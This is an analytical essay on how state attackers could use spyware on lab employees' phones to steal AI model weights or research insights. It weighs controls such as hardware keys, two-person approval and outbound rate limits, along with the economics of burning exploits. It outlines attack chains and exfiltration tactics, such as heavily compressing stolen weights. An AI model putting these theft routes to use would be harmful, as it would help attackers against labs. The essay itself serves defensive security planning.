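In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI on protecting data centres and model weights, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own machines, though labs will probably confine them to data centres. To reach weights on an employee's laptop, an attacker who had compromised the employee's phone would still have to get from the phone to the laptop.

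The argument therefore needs four steps:

1. The attacker infects the phone of a particular lab employee.
2. The phone yields something useful, such as a way to log in or a reason to blackmail somebody.
3. This gets the attacker into a system that holds the weights.
4. The attacker copies the weights out before anybody stops the transfer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the first two steps works half the time and each of the last two works one time in five. An attacker who targets one employee has a 1% chance of getting the weights. With 20 employees, at least one phone will almost certainly be useful, but the overall chance rises only to about 4%, because the last two steps depend on the lab's servers. The gain could be larger if one of the 20 has unusually broad access.

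### What a phone yields and which controls help

| What the attacker gets | How it could help reach the weights | Control that breaks the link |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and calls | They reveal who runs which system and what a routine request looks like | Keeping work conversations on company devices, and checking unusual requests in person |
| Sound from the room | It captures plans and technical details that nobody writes down | No phones in sensitive rooms |
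| Location | It shows when somebody is travelling and whom they meet | Keeping weights off laptops, so that a stolen one is worth less |
| Contacts | They show which colleagues have access and whom those colleagues trust | Approval by two people |
| Login codes and open sessions | They may open company accounts | Hardware security keys, and servers that accept only company devices |
| Debts, affairs, grievances or relatives abroad | They can help an attacker blackmail or recruit an employee | Approval by two people, and limits on data leaving |

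Login codes offer the most direct path from a phone to a company's systems. Many services confirm a login by sending a code to the phone, where an implant can read it. A *hardware security key* is a small device that an employee connects to a computer when logging in. The service sends the key a new challenge each time, and the key answers using a secret that never leaves it, so no code goes to the phone. In December 2024, after Salt Typhoon broke into American phone companies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised people at high risk to use these keys instead of codes sent by text.

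A key protects only the login. Afterwards, the app or browser stores a *session token*, a piece of data that shows the user has already logged in. Someone who copies the token may be able to use the account without the key until the token expires. A lab can guard against this by making its important systems accept connections only from *managed devices*, which the employer has registered and configured. A token copied to the attacker's own computer then doesn't work.

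This protection is weaker if the phone is a managed device, or if employees approve their logins on it. An employer can enforce updates on a managed phone and restrict its apps, but a zero-click exploit can still infect it. The safest arrangement gives phones no access to the systems that hold weights, even if employees may use their phones for email.

A two-person rule requires a second authorised employee to approve any export of model weights, which limits what an attacker can get by blackmailing one person. The rule fails if the second person approves requests out of habit, and an attacker who has read months of messages can tell which colleagues do that and how to word a request. The approver should therefore confirm the request with the person who made it, preferably face to face.

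Limits on the rate of outgoing data slow a theft even if both people are deceived. At a gigabit per second, a terabyte leaves a data centre in a little over two hours. At ten megabits per second it takes about nine days, and at one megabit about three months, which gives the lab much more time to notice the transfer. The limit has to cover every route out, including backups and transfers to other data centres, or an attacker will use the fastest one.

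Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced several of these controls. It required two people to authorise access to model weights, restricted which programs could run on staff computers and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Labs have published much less about their security requirements for employees' phones.

An infrastructure engineer's phone may be more valuable to an attacker than the chief executive's. The chief executive's phone would reveal strategy and negotiations, but its owner may have no technical access to the model weights. An engineer unknown outside the company may be able to change the permissions on the servers. An attacker who starts with the chief executive might learn that engineer's name, but would then have to compromise a second phone.

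### Room audio and the recorder at OpenAI

An implant can record meetings through a phone's microphone. A criminal case involving OpenAI suggests that someone thought such recordings were worth a serious risk. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a hidden recorder on 30 September in a conference room used by executives. The recorder, whose contents were encrypted, was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September.

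Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, after a listening device was found in one of the company's conference rooms. Cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

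It is unknown whether a state was involved. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family when they argued against his release, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The judge kept him in custody as a flight risk. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported his release in November and quoted his lawyer as looking forward to defending the case.

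If the allegation is true, an insider tried to get with a small recorder what a spyware operator could have got from an executive's phone. The recorder was much cheaper than a zero-click exploit, but staff found it within days, and it led investigators to a suspect. A phone in the same meeting would have attracted no attention. Banning phones from the room would have kept out an infected phone but not this recorder, so a lab also has to search its rooms.

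### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A lab's *algorithmic insights* are much easier to steal through a phone than its model weights. These insights are the techniques and design knowledge that improve a model or make it cheaper to train, and a rival that learns one can use it in its own models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

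Most of the controls that protect model weights don't work for research insights, because insights are so much smaller. If a researcher says over dinner that a certain change to the training data halved the cost, the useful part is one sentence. That is too little data for a limit on outgoing traffic to catch, and nobody has to approve the conversation. RAND counts 44 ways to attack such insights and proposes five levels of protection, but insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a lab can't secure them all in one place.

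The argument from infected phones is therefore much stronger if its conclusion is that states can steal AI secrets, because an attacker may need only the first two of the four steps to do that. A stolen model works as soon as somebody runs it, but a rival that overheard a remark would still have to check whether the remark was right, and would need chips and skilled people to use it.

### RAND's attacker tiers and security levels

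The terms usually used to describe how well a lab protects its weights come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report divides attacks into five tiers of *operational capacity* (OC), according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Tier | Kind of operation | Roughly the most it involves |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
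| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Each of the five security levels matches one of these tiers. A lab at SL3, for example, can probably keep its weights safe from OC3 operations. Because the tiers describe operations, the same agency might run an OC4 operation against one lab and make another lab a priority for an OC5 operation.

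Attackers at more than one tier can carry out phone attacks. A standard Pegasus licence cost European governments $7 million, most of the budget of an OC4 operation, but a government that already has one can target a lab employee for little extra. Leaked kits such as Coruna let criminals attack outdated iPhones. A lab that wants protection at SL4 should assume that some of its employees' phones are infected and design its servers accordingly. The same assumption makes sense at SL3 for employees who don't install updates.

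Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, puts the number of attack routes at 38. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain* says they fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. A phone attack can combine several of these, since the exploit runs unauthorised code, the stolen login code is a credential, and blackmail falls under human intelligence, another of the nine. The number of routes therefore can't show what share of the danger comes from phones.

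RAND recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Both measures make an average employee's phone less useful to an attacker, but they concentrate the danger on the phones of the few people who still have access.

Later work has concentrated on the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for AI data centres and defines SL5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable institutions. The definition is cautious because people outside those institutions know little about what they can do.

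### The NICKNAME dispute

The main public evidence of zero-click attacks on people at AI companies comes from iVerify, which sells phone security. *What's in a (Nick)name*, which it published in June 2025, analyzes a flaw iVerify called NICKNAME in imagent, the iPhone process that handles iMessage traffic.

When you change the name or photo that you share with your iMessage contacts, their phones receive a "Nickname Update". Before Apple's fix in iOS 18.3, one part of imagent, the process that handles iMessage, could change the list of updates while another part was reading it. Several updates in quick succession could make imagent use memory it had already released, and crash. An attacker who controlled the timing might be able to turn such a crash into the first stage of an exploit chain.

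Between April 2024 and January 2025, iVerify collected crash data from nearly 50,000 devices. It believes that an attacker targeted six of them. Four had signs of NICKNAME, and iVerify says two showed "clear signs" of successful exploitation. The technical report is more cautious and expresses "moderate confidence" that at least one device was compromised. iVerify based its suspicion on several observations:

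- It saw these crashes only on phones of people whom a state might want to spy on.
- Apple sent a threat notification to a senior official in the European Union about 30 days after such a crash.
- On one phone, something changed and emptied several message folders about 20 seconds after the crash. There was similar activity about 80 days later.
- All the suspected victims had been targets of Chinese state hackers, or had done business or activism of interest to the Chinese government.

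The rarity of the crashes is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. This kind of bug occurs only when two events happen at almost the same instant, so it is rare even without an attacker. iVerify also gives three different figures for the crashes' share of all its crash logs: less than 0.001% in the report's text, 0.0016% in its table and 0.0001% in the company's blog post. By the table's figures, Nickname Updates accounted for more than a third of all imagent crashes, which were themselves rare.

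It is harder to explain why only prominent people were affected. If one in ten phones in the sample belonged to someone iVerify would call high-risk, the probability that all four crashes happened on such phones by luck would be 0.01%. If four in ten did, it would be about 2.6%. iVerify says most of its users are ordinary employees and consumers, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But politicians and executives may have more contacts than other people. If so, they would receive more updates, sometimes in quick succession, and the bug would affect them more often without any attack.

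The other observations have innocent explanations too. Apple's notification suggests somebody targeted the official, but it doesn't connect the attack to the crash. The owner of the phone with the emptied folders may have deleted messages in bulk, although iVerify points out that the deletion happened well outside business hours. iVerify did not capture an exploit or implant. In its own tests, it could send a Nickname Update only after the two phones had been in contact, and it doesn't know how an attacker would get around this.

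SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals* dates the most recent incidents to March 2025. Apple had fixed the iMessage flaw in iOS 18.3, released in January, so any attack in March must have hit a phone running older software or used another flaw.

Apple rejected iVerify's interpretation. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told Axios (*Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S*, 2025) that Apple's data pointed to a "conventional software bug" and that it knew of no credible sign of an attack. Apple can see crashes on far more phones than iVerify can, so it should know whether the bug also affected ordinary users. But it hasn't published that data, and it has an interest in its phones appearing safe. NowSecure (2025), another mobile security company, found iVerify's analysis credible and compared the crashes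 to those in earlier zero-click attacks, though it has a commercial interest in phones appearing vulnerable.

A targeted attack is a reasonable explanation for the crashes, but the evidence doesn't prove there was one. The evidence for a link to AI is even weaker. iVerify's blog post mentions people at "A.I. companies", its technical report says only "tech companies", and Axios wrote of a single AI company. None of the three gives the person's job or says what an attacker might have taken.

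### Warnings to technical staff

A better-documented case of spyware targeting someone who builds sensitive technology involves a developer of iPhone exploits. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that Apple had warned him that March that his phone had been targeted. He had worked at Trenchant, the American exploit maker, until it fired him over a leak for which its general manager was later convicted. A first examination of his phone found no sign of infection, and he didn't want to hand over the full backup that a deeper one would have required. TechCrunch's sources said that other exploit developers had received warnings too.

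This suggests that attackers target engineers for their knowledge or access, as well as journalists and politicians for what they say. The comparison with AI staff is still imperfect, because an exploit developer's knowledge is immediately useful to anyone who hacks phones, and the leak investigation gave several parties a reason to be interested in him.

No AI lab employee appears to have been publicly named as having received a spyware warning or had a confirmed infection. Smalley noted that the people who came forward after Apple's October 2026 wave of warnings included a reporter and a filmmaker. After the August wave, a Ukrainian soldier said he and others in the military had received warnings, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware*.

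The lack of publicly named targets at AI labs is weak evidence that nobody there has been targeted. A journalist may be proud to publicise a spyware warning, but a lab employee who does so alarms colleagues and investors and tells the attacker that the lab is investigating. If the lab's own security team examined the phone, it would probably keep the result private too.

### The weakest point, or one route among several

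iVerify and others in the mobile security industry argue that phones are an organisation's neglected weak point. A lab can put its servers behind guards and monitor every connection to them, while its researchers carry personal phones that it can't inspect to meetings and home again. The experience of governments supports this view, since attackers infected ministers' phones in countries with capable intelligence services.

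The public cases at technology companies point towards insiders and ordinary phishing:

- The US Department of Justice charged a Google employee in March 2024 with moving AI trade secrets to a personal account while he was secretly involved with Chinese AI companies.
- The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes staff accused of passing users' private information to Saudi officials.
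- Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reported that a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal AI policy experts' logins.

None of these required a phone exploit. An employee who already has access can skip the first three of the four steps, and a flaw in the cloud systems where a lab runs its models may expose the weights without involving any employee. Insiders and phishing emails are also easier to discover than a good implant, so a list of known cases will understate the role of phones.

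AI labs seem to be focusing their security efforts on insiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal risks. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing warns of applicants with false identities and of states putting pressure on employees after they join. Vetting and office restrictions don't stop an approved employee from carrying an infected phone into the building.

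A phone is probably a secondary route to stealing weights at a lab that uses the controls above, because an attacker would still need access to the servers. It could be the easiest route at a lab where one person with a login code can export a model. An executive's or senior researcher's phone may be an outsider's best single source of information about a lab's plans and techniques.

A phone can also help an attacker find an employee to recruit or pressure. Someone who reads an engineer's messages for three months may learn that the engineer has debts, resents a manager or worries about parents who live under the attacker's government. If the engineer then stole for the attacker, the theft would look like an insider case, and investigators might never examine the phone. Labs should therefore ask employees to report spyware warnings, including those on personal phones, and make sure nobody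 loses access or standing for doing so.

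## Whether the risk of burning exploits delays the theft of model weights

A good exploit chain is expensive and each use might burn it, which could slow down a state that wants to steal model weights through employees' phones. If phones are well defended, the attacker has only a few working chains, so it either holds back or attacks and risks losing months replacing a burned chain. Axelrod and Iliev analyzed this choice for computer attacks in general in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). Waiting saves an exploit for a more important occasion, but the flaw may be fixed in the meantime even if nobody uses it.

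The argument relies on four premises:

1. The lab, or somebody else, can detect an attack on an employee's phone.
2. Detection comes before the attacker has the weights.
3. The attacker has few spare chains.
4. The attacker values the chain more than the weights.

An attacker that expects detection and puts a high value on its exploit chain will hold back. After an attack, the time the attacker loses depends on how early the lab notices and how many spare chains the attacker has. A lab that keeps its good detection secret can delay an attacker but won't deter one.

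### Detecting the attack in time

Investigators have caught many zero-click attacks, but few of them quickly. Spain took about 11 months to find Pegasus on its prime minister's phone, and the campaign that Kaspersky noticed on its own Wi-Fi had left traces going back four years. An AI lab that examined its employees' phones every week might find infections much sooner, but no lab has published results from such checks.

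The figures for attacks on organisations in general are more encouraging. *Racing the Patch* examined 60 state-linked hacking campaigns from January 2024 to July 2025. Defenders took 42 days to detect those that used zero-days, compared with 156 days for those that relied on legitimate software already on the victim's systems. But only about five of the 60 campaigns used zero-days to get in, and the sample excludes campaigns that nobody detected. Detection on phones probably takes longer than 42 days.

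Whether 42 days is fast enough depends on how long the theft takes. With outgoing data limited to one megabit per second, as in the earlier example, a terabyte takes about three months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows how an attacker could shorten this by compressing the weights much more than usual. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs efficiently, but a thief can spend computing time restoring the weights later. Tenfold compression, for example, would cut three months to about nine days. A lab should therefore base its limit on outgoing data on the compressed size of the weights.

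The lab may also catch the theft at the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers an intruder who fully controls the server that runs a model. The theft is easier to detect because weights are large and the server's normal output, mostly text, is predictable. But a popular model answers an enormous number of requests, and the intruder can hide the theft among them. Catching the theft at the server saves the weights, but it burns the phone exploit only if investigators trace the intrusion back to a phone.

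### Spare chains and replacements

For *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025), DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about thirty people from the exploit trade, government and security research. Developing a zero-day exploit for a widely used product can take 6 to 18 months of full-time work, and a former White House cyber official told her that a single bug may cost a government $750,000 to $1 million. But a burned exploit chain often needs only one new link, and NSO replaced its first WhatsApp exploit in about two months.

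Some customers won't have to wait for a replacement when an exploit is burned. DeSombre Bernsen reports that governments can pay some companies a flat yearly fee for everything those companies find, which may include a replacement. DarkSword's developers already had a second way into Safari when Apple closed the first.

The premise that attackers have few spare exploits is plausible for a standard operation but weak for a top-priority one. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading agency has at most a year and $10 million, so losing an exploit chain and six months would hurt it. A top-priority operation with $1 billion could buy 50 phone exploits at $20 million each, the highest price Operation Zero has advertised.

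Spare exploit chains can also fail together if they share a kernel exploit, or if somebody else burns them. Different researchers increasingly find the same bugs, and DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure an exploit is theirs alone.

A burned exploit chain still has some value. DeSombre Bernsen found that China extends the life of its exploits by using them as n-days, after the vulnerabilities are publicly known. *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones* (Mendes, 2026) reported a new version of DarkSword almost seven months after Google had described the original. Such exploits are useless against a lab whose employees keep their phones updated.

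### A small model of the delay

All the numbers in this model are invented. An attacker needs to infect 20 phones one after another, because each reveals whom to target next. One detection makes the exploit chain unusable, and replacing it takes six months. If *p* is the chance of detection per infection, all 20 infections go undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^20. If the attacker has no spare exploit chain, the expected delay is six months multiplied by the chance of at least one detection.

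| | *p* = 2% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 20 infections go unseen | 67% | 1% |
| Expected delay with no spare chain | 2.0 months | 5.9 months |
| With one spare | 0.4 months | 5.6 months |
| With seven spares | Almost none | 0.2 months |
| If detection comes after the weights are gone | None | None |

One spare nearly eliminates the delay when detection is rare. At 20%, the attacker would probably lose the spare as well.

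The table counts only one six-month wait for a replacement exploit chain. If replacements can be burned too, 20 infections that each have a 20% chance of burning the chain will burn four chains on average, which delays an attacker without spares by about two years. This assumes that the attacker keeps whatever it learned from the earlier phones.

Making the attacker start over can matter much more than burning its exploit. This happens if the lab replaces phones, cancels logins and changes who has access after each detection. If each infection has a 2% chance of being detected, the expected delay is still only about three months. At 20%, the attacker would need 87 exploit chains on average to get through 20 infections in a row undetected, which means waiting about 43 years. Any agency would give up on phones rather than try this.

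An attacker that already knows its 20 targets can infect all their phones on the same night. A fix released a week later doesn't remove the implants, so burning the exploit chain protects only people whose phones aren't infected yet.

### The value of an exploit against the value of weights

Axelrod and Iliev call the chance that an exploit survives the year unused its *persistence* (*P*) and the chance that it survives being used its *stealth* (*S*). Let *V* be the exploit's value to its owner, *s* the gain from an attack now, and *w* a discount for gains that come a year later, which they set at 0.9. Attacking now is worth *s* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*. The attacker should therefore strike if

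*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

Because *w*(*P* − *S*) is always less than 1, holding back an exploit is never worthwhile when the expected gain from using it exceeds the exploit's value.

In the earlier example based on RAND's data, an unused five-flaw chain had a 75% chance of lasting a year. If each infection has a 2% chance of exposing the chain, 20 infections reduce that to 50%, and the attacker should attack if it expects to gain more than 22% of the chain's value. If each infection has a 20% chance of exposing it, the chain has only a 1% chance of lasting the year, and the threshold rises to 67%.

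Suppose the chain is worth $20 million and the weights $200 million. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so $200 million is a modest figure. Infecting phones doesn't guarantee getting the weights. In the earlier example with 20 employees, the overall chance of theft was about 4%, which makes the expected gain $8 million. The attacker should strike at 2% detection, where the threshold is about $4.5 million, and hold back at 20%, where it is about $13 million. If better server security halved the chance of theft, the expected gain would be $4 million and the attacker should hold back in both cases.

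These results depend heavily on what the weights are worth to a state, which could be far more than they cost to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival who stole them could erase years of technological advantage. If the weights were worth $2 billion, the expected gain would be $80 million, and the attacker should strike however good the detection is. Even if the theft failed, the phones would yield research secrets. But an agency may need the same chain for a foreign leader's phone during a crisis, which would make the chain worth more than its market price.

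Attackers probably value a leading model's weights more than the exploit chain. But hacking phones at a well-defended lab gives a state only a small chance of getting the weights, and it may well value the chain more than that.

### Weights as a prize worth several exploits

States have used up several zero-days on one target before. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, used four to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant. It went undetected for 17 months, and Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran's programme by about six months. Under their model, it is best to use such an exploit immediately, because the stakes were high and a chain of four zero-days was unlikely to keep working if saved for later. A state willing to use up four zero-days to delay a rival's nuclear programme by six months might do the same to steal a frontier model's weights.

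Model weights differ from that plant as a target because labs keep producing better models. Waiting makes more sense when very large stakes are rare, so an attacker might save its exploit chain for a more valuable model. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is mainly intended for a lab close to fully automating AI research, and it expects states to have strong incentives to steal such a lab's models.

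Attackers' restraint is therefore less reassuring, since they might leave today's models alone and strike when a theft would do the most harm. Axelrod and Iliev caution defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate. If a lab sees no attacks for a year, its defences could be working, or an attacker could be waiting.

### Other routes and cheaper chains

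An agency that doesn't want to risk exposing a phone exploit chain can use other methods. In *Racing the Patch*, 40% of the campaigns began by deceiving someone, 13% with n-days and 8% with zero-days. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* describes exploits for equipment at the edge of company networks as "affordable enough to burn". A hidden recorder is cheaper still. Uren (2026) noted in *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident* that the one found at OpenAI was built on a $13.90 circuit board.

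These alternatives limit how much delay a burned chain can cause. If a phone campaign would take four months and recruiting an insider would take seven, losing the chain delays the theft by at most about three months plus the time already spent on phones, even if replacing the chain takes two years. Pushing attackers towards other routes can still help the defender, because police can arrest and question an insider, and a phishing email leaves a copy.

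AI could also make burned exploits faster to replace. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues, however, that finding more bugs doesn't automatically produce more exploits. A bug may not give the attacker the right kind of control, may not combine with others into a reliable exploit, or may fail against the target's protections. This argument has weakened since May 2026, because Calif has since said it can build phone attacks within hours using an unreleased OpenAI model. If a state could replace a burned chain in a week, the expected delay in the 20% column would fall from 5.9 months to about a week.

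Attackers would also have less reason to wait. If AI reduced an unused chain's chance of lasting the year from 75% to 17%, as in the earlier example, the threshold for striking with a 2% chance of detection would fall from 22% of the chain's value to 5%. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that a growing market for exploits would likewise encourage earlier attacks.

Removing intruders and cancelling the logins they stole works even if exploits are free, which matters because a lab can't count on phone makers using AI to make exploit chains scarce again.

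### Whether raising attackers' costs works against states

Security researchers call this strategy *cost imposition*. Most of the published evidence on it concerns computer networks. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) cites data from the security company Mandiant showing that the time organisations take to detect and remove intruders fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Aspen Digital takes the growth in known zero-days, from about 30 a year up to 2020 to roughly 85 a year since, as evidence of rising costs, though better detection probably explains part of that growth.

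Healey and Jain found no comparable fall in the damage from attacks. They expect higher costs to drive out weak attackers first, leaving "fewer but fiercer predators". A leading intelligence agency would therefore be among the last to give up. The US military has tried a more aggressive approach for eight years, constantly disrupting foreign hackers' operations. A critique in Lawfare expresses doubt that this makes cyberspace more stable.

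None of this work measures how long a state has put off stealing weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Attackers may have held back, failed, or succeeded undetected.

### What a lab should buy

Fast detection on employees' phones is worth paying for, especially for the few people who can change access to the weights. The lab could collect diagnostic logs every week and monitor its office Wi-Fi, as Kaspersky did. If a theft takes two months, a check that catches 20% of infections within a week is more useful than a more thorough one that catches 60% after a year. The lab also needs a plan to replace phones and cancel logins on the day it finds an infection, because this forces the attacker to start over.

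A lab that captures an exploit should send the sample to Apple or Google. If it keeps the sample private, the attacker may lose one target but can still use the exploit chain against every other lab. Kovacs (2026), in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, reported that Meta's security team found an exploited iPhone flaw and told Apple, which fixed it in September 2026. A lab may want to watch the intruder for a few days before reporting, since a fix reveals that somebody has discovered the attack, but other targets remain exposed while it waits.

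Detection is more valuable when access is designed so that an attacker has to compromise many people. With a 10% chance of detection per phone, an attacker who needs two phones has a 19% chance of being caught, and one who needs ten has a 65% chance. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends splitting cryptographic secrets between people so that no one person can authorise an operation on the weights. It also requires two authorised people to be present in the most protected areas and bans wireless devices there, which keeps phones out.

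This works only if the attacker needs all ten people. If any one of them can export the weights, each additional person gives the attacker another chance. Research insights can mostly be stolen from any one person too, so an attacker who wants those could get them before anyone burns the exploit.
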